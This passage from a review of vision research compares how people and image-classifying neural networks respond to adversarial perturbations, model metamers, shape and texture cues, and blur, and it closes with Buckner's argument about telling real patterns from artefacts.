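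An l2 norm of 30 is almost five times the norm of a full 4/255 perturbation on pictures of this size. Many of these pictures aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, but they show that people's categories can change over surprisingly short distances in pixel space. People also misread some attacked pictures, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude from these that making models more human-like won't by itself solve adversarial robustness.

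Researchers still disagree about how much people share with standard networks. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that attacks without special constraints produce perturbations containing features people can identify. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could often predict a machine's label, even for pictures resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of that agreement to educated guesses from colour and the limited choice of answers, and reports that agreement fell close to chance with better controls. Many of these pictures were synthetic patterns, so the dispute has less bearing on small changes to photographs.

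### Different pictures that a model treats as alike

Adversarial examples test whether a model responds too strongly to a small change. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model fails to respond to changes that are obvious to people. Two inputs that a model represents in the same way are called model metamers. For example, a model that only adds up four pixels can't distinguish the row 8, 8, 8, 8 from the row 16, 0, 16, 0, though a person would see a plain patch in the first and stripes in the second.

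The team started from random noise and adjusted it until a chosen network layer responded almost as it did to a natural photograph. Ilyas and colleagues had built their robust dataset in much the same way. People then tried to assign each adjusted image, called a metamer, to one of 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early layers, but did little better than chance on those from the last layers of ten standard networks. The networks still gave these metamers the original label. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did speech-recognition networks.

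Training networks to rely more on shape left their metamers just as unrecognisable, so a preference for texture doesn't explain the failure. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable, though those from late layers remained harder to recognise than photographs. Smoothing a standard network's metamers helped less, so the benefit of adversarial training didn't come only from removing high frequencies. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness correlated only weakly with how recognisable the metamers were, and the correlation could have arisen by chance.

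Other networks usually couldn't recognise a standard network's late metamers, and they were best at recognising the ones that people also recognised best. Many of the changes that a network ignores are therefore specific to that network. Metamers are strong evidence that human and model representations differ, but they show which changes models ignore, while adversarial perturbations exploit changes that models respond to.

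### Shape, texture and blur

Geirhos and colleagues tested people and standard convolutional networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People almost always chose the shape, while the networks usually chose the texture. Many researchers concluded that such networks are biased towards texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this. They point out that the artificial texture covered the background as well as the object and often included pieces of shape. People also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape. They argue that a choice between conflicting cues doesn't show how much a network needs either cue in an ordinary picture.

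In their own test, they weakened one cue at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut pictures into pieces and shuffled them, using a 3 by 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. They smoothed texture with a filter that preserves strong edges. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
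|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 depended most on local shape. Better training removed much of that dependence without changing the basic architecture, and CLIP came closest to people. This is further evidence that CLIP doesn't rely mainly on fine texture.

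The test may understate the role of texture, because the filter left about half of the texture in place by the team's own measure. Shuffling pieces of an image also creates artificial edges, which some modern training methods may prepare networks to ignore. The results also varied by image type, with networks trained on satellite and aerial photographs relying more on texture and those trained on medical images relying more on colour.

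Wolff and colleagues found that blurring the pictures given to models removes some of the difference between models and people. They measured error consistency, which is 1 if two observers get exactly the same pictures wrong and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. Blurring test pictures with a Gaussian filter 2.5 pixels wide raised the error consistency between a large CLIP model and people from 0.28 to 0.37, which roughly halved the gap to the error consistency between people. Blurring also made the model classify pictures by shape more often.

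The team attributes the improvement to low-pass filtering in human vision, because the best blur roughly matched human contrast sensitivity at 200 milliseconds, which is how long people saw the pictures. So models and people may seem to represent images differently partly because different information reaches them. However, error consistency also depends on accuracy, so blurring could improve the score partly by bringing the model's accuracy closer to people's.

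The result also complicates the idea that people use one fixed frequency band. By calculation, the best blur leaves about 15% of the amplitude at 28 cycles per picture and almost nothing at 56, so it removes most of the band that Subramanian and colleagues identified. Their participants had unlimited time and used their own screens, and their test added noise instead of removing detail. The frequencies that make a model more human-like may depend on how people view the pictures and what the experiment measures.

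### Hidden patterns, artefacts or different weights?

These differences have three main interpretations. Models may detect real patterns that people miss, they may detect artefacts of their datasets and architecture, or they may share many features with people but weight them differently. Each could be right for some perturbations.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) explains why predictive success can't separate real patterns from artefacts. He starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which "grue" means green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", so the observations alone don't tell us whether to expect green or blue emeralds afterwards. Willard Van Orman Quine answered that evolution has given people a sense of similarity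 that picks out useful properties such as green. Buckner points out that this is only a practical reason to trust human categories. If networks predict protein folding, for example, better with features that people can't grasp, scientists might do well to use those features.

Researchers first need to know which features are artefacts. A lens flare in a photograph comes from the camera, but it predicts a bright light nearby. In the Gibbs phenomenon, ripples appear beside a sharp edge that has been rebuilt from too few waves. The ripples predict a real edge but aren't part of the object. Buckner therefore calls for a theory of artefacts in deep learning.

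His argument limits what the fixed-rule experiment can show. A trace of a camera or of JPEG compression could pass the same test if the new photographs came from similar sources. If accuracy held up when the test was repeated on photographs taken with other cameras and processed by other software, the patterns would more likely belong to the objects.

Artefacts of individual models clearly exist as well, as Nakkiran's perturbations and the metamers show.

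The experiments with people are the best evidence that people and networks give different weights to the same signals. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that both respond to some of the same complex statistics of natural images, but that the perturbation outweighs the visible object only in the networks' decisions. JPEG traces are unlikely to explain the shared response, because people have presumably never learned to associate compression settings with particular objects. But the perturbations came from attacks on several networks at once, which favours widely shared features, so the result may not extend to perturbations made for one network.

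Differences in how models and people weight features can't fully explain why they see differently. If a late layer kept all the features that people use, a metamer that closely matched that layer should normally be recognisable to people, but metamers from standard networks often aren't. These networks must therefore also discard some information that people need.

People also affect which features count as non-robust. Buckner uses the term to mean incomprehensible to humans. The formal definition doesn't mention people, but researchers choose the allowed perturbations because people usually consider them irrelevant. The results of Gaziv and colleagues suggest that if researchers allowed every perturbation with an l2 norm of 30, some features people use to recognise animals would be non-robust too. For a program that identifies which camera took a photograph, the task is to detect the faint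 traces the camera leaves, so a perturbation that erases them is a relevant change.
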